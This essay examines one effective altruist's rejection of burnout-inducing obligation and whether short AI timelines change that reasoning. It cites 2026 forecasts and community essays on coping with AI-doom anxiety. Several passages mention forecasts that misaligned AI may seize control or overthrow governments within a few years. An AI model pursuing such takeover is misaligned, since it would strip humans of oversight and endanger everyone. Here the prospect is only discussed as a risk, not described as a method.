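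Sebo (2024), in *Esoteric Altruism*, considers the related problem that utilitarianism may imply that nobody should accept it in practice. Sebo suggests that effective altruism could be more vulnerable to this objection than utilitarianism because effective altruism is a practical project. If total devotion makes people less useful, the movement may have to advise its most devoted members to stop thinking like effective altruists.

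Alterman partly concedes the point about the trick. Ronja, the reader who had been asked why anyone would study anthropology, wrote that the optimising part of her let go only when it saw that it was failing by its own standards. Alterman replied that a similar dialogue with his "optimizer-self" had helped him a lot. Greenberg noticed that the advice Alterman would give his younger self still sounded instrumental. Alterman agreed, and said he would question the "should" only after giving that advice.

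People can test whether they have got past the trick by asking whether they would keep making art if they learned that it reduced their impact. Alterman's stated view implies that he would, at least some of the time. But he also tells readers that a fuller life makes them more useful, and anyone persuaded only by that claim has a reason to go back to fourteen-hour days if the claim proves false.

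## Whether a near AI catastrophe would change the answer

Alterman stopped driving himself by obligation partly because he thought the work would take a long time. He expected obligation to get him through "one strenuous sprint" and then leave him unable to help anyone. Someone who expects AGI in two years can accept this and still disagree with him about how to live, because there may only be time for one sprint. They could argue that friends, art and phone calls home can wait until the danger is over, and that burnout won't matter if no one survives.

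### What Alterman concedes

Alterman grants much of this in a footnote, where he writes that his argument may apply only to effective altruists who see improving the world as a marathon. He says people with short timelines might still endorse burning out the most dedicated until the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity, safe from extinction, would take its time deciding what to do next. He calls such people "cold cold benevolent bastards" and adds a face sticking its tongue out. He plainly dislikes their conclusion, but he doesn't argue against it there.

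In the comments, a reader worried that a movement full of brilliant young people burning out in despair would make altruism look like suffering. Alterman shared the worry, but granted that anyone who expected AGI within a few years might not care how altruism looked. He then wrote, no later than 27 September 2022, "I do not believe AGI is coming within a few years." If he did believe it, he added, he might still want a community whose members support all of one another's aims, because short timelines could require a great deal of trust and coordination, though he stressed the "might".

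His provisional reply to Braxton contains a second argument. In ordinary times, he wrote, it makes no sense to rank eating well above sleeping well, but if supply chains failed he might give up sleep to look for food. Similarly, he would put off his art project if a friend he rarely saw missed a connection and was stuck in Berlin for one night. He acknowledged that the world may always be in such an emergency. He answered that a forager who never sleeps will eventually forage badly, and that if he put off his art every night he would become worse company for his friends. Letting effective altruism crowd out the rest of life seemed to undermine the altruism in the long term for roughly everyone he knew.

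He admitted that this position "often goes out the window" when he meets acute suffering, especially when he thinks of the millions who may be suffering the same way out of sight. On the Berlin subway, for example, he saw a barefoot woman with an open wound who seemed dazed and looked hopeless, and he couldn't really talk to her because he spoke no German. He holds this view on reflection, but it doesn't protect him from the feeling of emergency that once dominated his life.

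### Forecasts four years later

Many people who follow AI closely now expect what Alterman did not expect in 2022. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thought 2027 plausible. He changed his mind because AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, and because it was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

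Two weeks later he brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) published their conversation as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

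The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, was more worried about the coming year. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave one-in-three odds that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within twelve months. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thought there was a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war.

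Others expect fast progress without any of this. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering in a few years. He thinks this would make experiments much easier to run but would not make the models dramatically different in nature.

These forecasts are about different events, and someone can expect superintelligence soon without expecting extinction soon. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thought AI was likely to kill everybody within a few years, Kokotajlo corrected him. He expects misaligned AIs to be in charge in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially, but he does not think everyone will probably be dead by then.

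Alterman's forum comments contain no estimate later than the one from 2022, so it is unclear whether he still held it after the events of 2026.

### With two years left

If AGI is two years away, the argument about foraging becomes much weaker, because it is about what happens "eventually" and in the "long term". Lost sleep does damage within days, so giving up sleep is a bad idea on any timeline. Losing friends and art does damage more slowly. Alterman began to lose energy after a couple of years of his regime, and his worst period started in 2018, about five years after he discovered effective altruism. So most of the harm to him came after a two-year deadline would have passed, and he says the regime made him good at his job in the meantime.

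But nobody knows that the deadline is two years away, and someone who wrongly assumes it is could lose years of work. Suppose a driven person gets one and a half times as much done as a balanced one, but collapses after two years and needs three to recover, roughly as Alterman did. If AGI arrives in two years, the driven person will have done three years' worth of work and the balanced one two. If it takes ten years and the driven person repeats the cycle, the driven person will have done six years' worth and the balanced one ten. Being driven gains one year's work in the first case and loses four in the second. If these are the only two possibilities, it is the better choice only for someone more than 80% sure that AGI will arrive in two years. Neither Erdil nor Kokotajlo named a figure that high.

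The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on treating a year of work as equally valuable in both cases. A year may be worth more if AGI is close, because there is less time for anyone else to do the work. If it is worth four times as much in the two-year case as in the ten-year case, the threshold drops to 50%. Kokotajlo's odds would then favour the sprint, but Erdil's would not. So people who agree with Alterman about the effects of burnout can still reach opposite conclusions, depending on how much more they think work counts when AGI is close.

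One commenter on the essay had short timelines but still preferred working smarter to working harder. The commenter wrote that even with little time left, the right action is unclear, and people need time to digest and think about what they read. This argument holds up well if only two years remain, because working a fourteenth hour in a day doesn't help if the project is the wrong one.

The argument about trust holds up only in part. The claim that coordination matters is more plausible than it was in 2022. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. If slowing down would help most, people's ability to act together may matter more than the hours they work. But people can sign a letter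 together without caring about each other's hobbies or children. The kind of community Alterman wants is also slow to build. His own took about a year to get going, so a group starting from nothing would use up much of the two years.

A short deadline also makes it riskier to put things off. If people get through the danger, two years without dancing or old friends is a modest loss, but if they don't, they never get the evenings they postponed. The sprint therefore makes most sense for someone who expects their own work to affect the outcome. On Alterman's view, someone who thinks the odds are bad and their influence slight has more reason to call their mother now than they would with forty years left. A strict impartialist such as Brad would reply that even a slight influence on billions of lives outweighs the call, which returns the dispute to whose joys count and by how much.

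### Fear without obligation

Another commenter on the essay had always seen moral obligation as a confusion, much as Alterman came to, and had never felt obliged to save the world. They panicked anyway, because their friends' worry about existential risk left them with the sense that feeling safe would be a lie until AI had turned out well. They described the feeling as "an IS not an OUGHT". Alterman's question about who holds the whip would not have helped, because the panic came from a belief about the world rather than about duty.

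The commenter's advice does not depend on timelines. They wrote that even if you had to stay up all night to stop something happening tomorrow, calm and steady focus would do better than adrenaline. They also thought people steer much worse when running from something than when moving towards something they want. This is a good answer to panic, but it doesn't settle how much of one's life to give to the work, because a calm person can still decide to work fourteen hours a day.

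The commenter recognised their own panic in "Here's the exit", an essay Valentine had posted on the rationality forum LessWrong. Valentine thinks that for many people there, fear of AI works like an addiction, because it distracts them from an older pain unrelated to AI. He thinks they have to face that pain to get "sober". In the comments he went further and said he saw basically no point in anyone working on AI risk until they had dissolved this fear or could reliably stop it from taking over.

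Alterman also traces his collapse to something inside himself, but he blames a philosophical mistake and, unlike Valentine, doesn't make recovery a condition of useful work. One of Valentine's readers objected to that condition, arguing that people still coming to terms with their emotions have done almost all the good and important work in history. Other readers reported that they felt no such panic and still thought AGI was likely to wipe out humanity. Their reports show that people can hold this belief without panicking, though they don't refute Valentine's account of those who do panic. Nobody can judge whether the arguments for catastrophe are sound from the mood of the people who believe them.

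*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 essay addressed to the same forum, proposes that people pause and seriously reconsider the focus on doom if 2028 comes and the situation still feels basically as it did in 2025. The writer argues that frightening people makes sense when a house is on fire, but not when it is sinking into quicksand over decades, because nobody can stay in fight-or-flight for that long. A friend of the writer's compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. The writer had also seen fear lead to deceit and to "the ends justify the means" thinking, which recalls how Alterman misled people in his driven years.

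The first reply to the essay was that 2028 was too early. Most people the commenter knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, so an uneventful 2028 would prove little. That objection has since lost some of its force, because forecasts like Kokotajlo's will have failed if nothing has happened by 2028. But the proposal now has another problem, because its condition was that things should feel the same as in 2025, and they already feel different after the advances that changed Patel's mind. A fixed date is still useful for individuals. Alterman might have stopped sooner if he had decided at the start when to check whether the sprint was working.

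### Grief and ordinary life

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* treats the feeling as closer to grief. Its author compares expecting doom to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that the patient is everyone, including the author and a daughter born the year before. The guide describes how to make room for the sadness without fighting it, lying to oneself or distracting oneself. The author says this means accepting the emotion but not the situation, and argues that a good person would not retire to the countryside, because there may be a 3% or 5% chance of survival, which is worth working for.

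The practical advice, which includes sleep, play, hobbies, music and time with family, is much like Alterman's. The author asks whether someone who had lost $999,000 of a million dollars in a fire would burn the last thousand. The reasoning is different. The author's foundational principle is to accumulate as much value as possible before the end, and one reason the author gives for having fun now is that it makes people more productive later. Alterman tried resting for that reason and it made him worse. He could more easily accept another of the guide's reasons, that good experiences count in themselves and the future may not arrive.

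The guide also has a rule for how hard to work, which Alterman lacks. Under this rule, people should play less and work more when a specific plan has a real chance of working, and give up less of the present when nothing seems to have much effect. The rule fits the two-year case well because it depends on whether effort makes a difference, not only on how much time is left.

In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) wrote for people deciding whether to save for retirement or have children. He thought it very likely that AGI would wipe out everything of value if people built it reasonably soon, but still argued that "Normal Life is Worth Living". He reasoned that a normal future might happen, and that people who are not ready for one will feel the strain long before it comes. He mentions RAND Corporation employees who planned nuclear strategy during the Cold War and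 didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live to use them. He advises people to save, to avoid large debts other than a mortgage, and to have children, who make the world better "even if the world then ends". He would consider different advice on children only for a very small number of people who are uniquely placed to help.

He agrees with Alterman that burning out does not help, but he relies more on uncertainty than on love and art being ends in themselves, so his advice is more sensitive to forecasts. In 2023 he wrote that even the most extreme timelines he had seen, with doom likely within the decade, were long enough for people to suffer from abandoning normal life. Some forecasts are now much shorter. He thought that living as if there were no tomorrow could be fun for a month or perhaps a year, but not for years, so his argument still holds for a two-year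 timeline, though by a smaller margin. It also requires only that the catastrophe be uncertain, not that it be far away. Even Christiano's odds imply only a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence that can overthrow the government within the next year.

Some people already live roughly as Alterman recommends while expecting the end soon. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* describes people who believe superintelligence is near and are calm about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, says he was born with a terminal condition called ageing, later got multiple sclerosis, and now counts AI as a third. The writer Ozy, who could expect to live another 47 years, objected that they would be upset to learn they had only five. The interviewees thought this naive, since a car, cancer or a nuclear war could always have killed Ozy sooner. They see AI as a much worse version of a problem everyone already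 lives with.

Ben Woden, who manages operations at a fellowship programme for AI researchers, told Ozy he would prefer to die fighting, meaning he would stay in his job. He also said that everyone dying would be bad mostly because people could no longer do things that are good. Alterman puts the partner's cheek and the future of humanity on the same list for much the same reason. Duncan Sabien would rather die having had fun on the trampoline than crying to the "Moonlight Sonata". But Ozy set out to write about calm people, so the article can't show how common they are or whether calm makes them better at their work.

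Woden's and Sabien's remarks appear in *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, a hostile review. The reviewer thinks such people are performing a fear they do not feel, and sees real fear in residents who go to town-hall meetings to fight data centres. One of Ozy's readers similarly wondered whether people who had changed their lives so little really believed their timelines, but also suggested that holidays and childcare might be the best use of the time. If Alterman is right, such small changes are to be expected, because someone who already has room for the things they love has less to change when their timelines shorten.

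Another reader could not share the calm at all. They had problems to solve and results to write up, and had taken comfort in thinking that people would remember the work after they died. Gray's comparison with ageing does not restore that comfort, because people who die of old age usually leave behind others who can remember their work.
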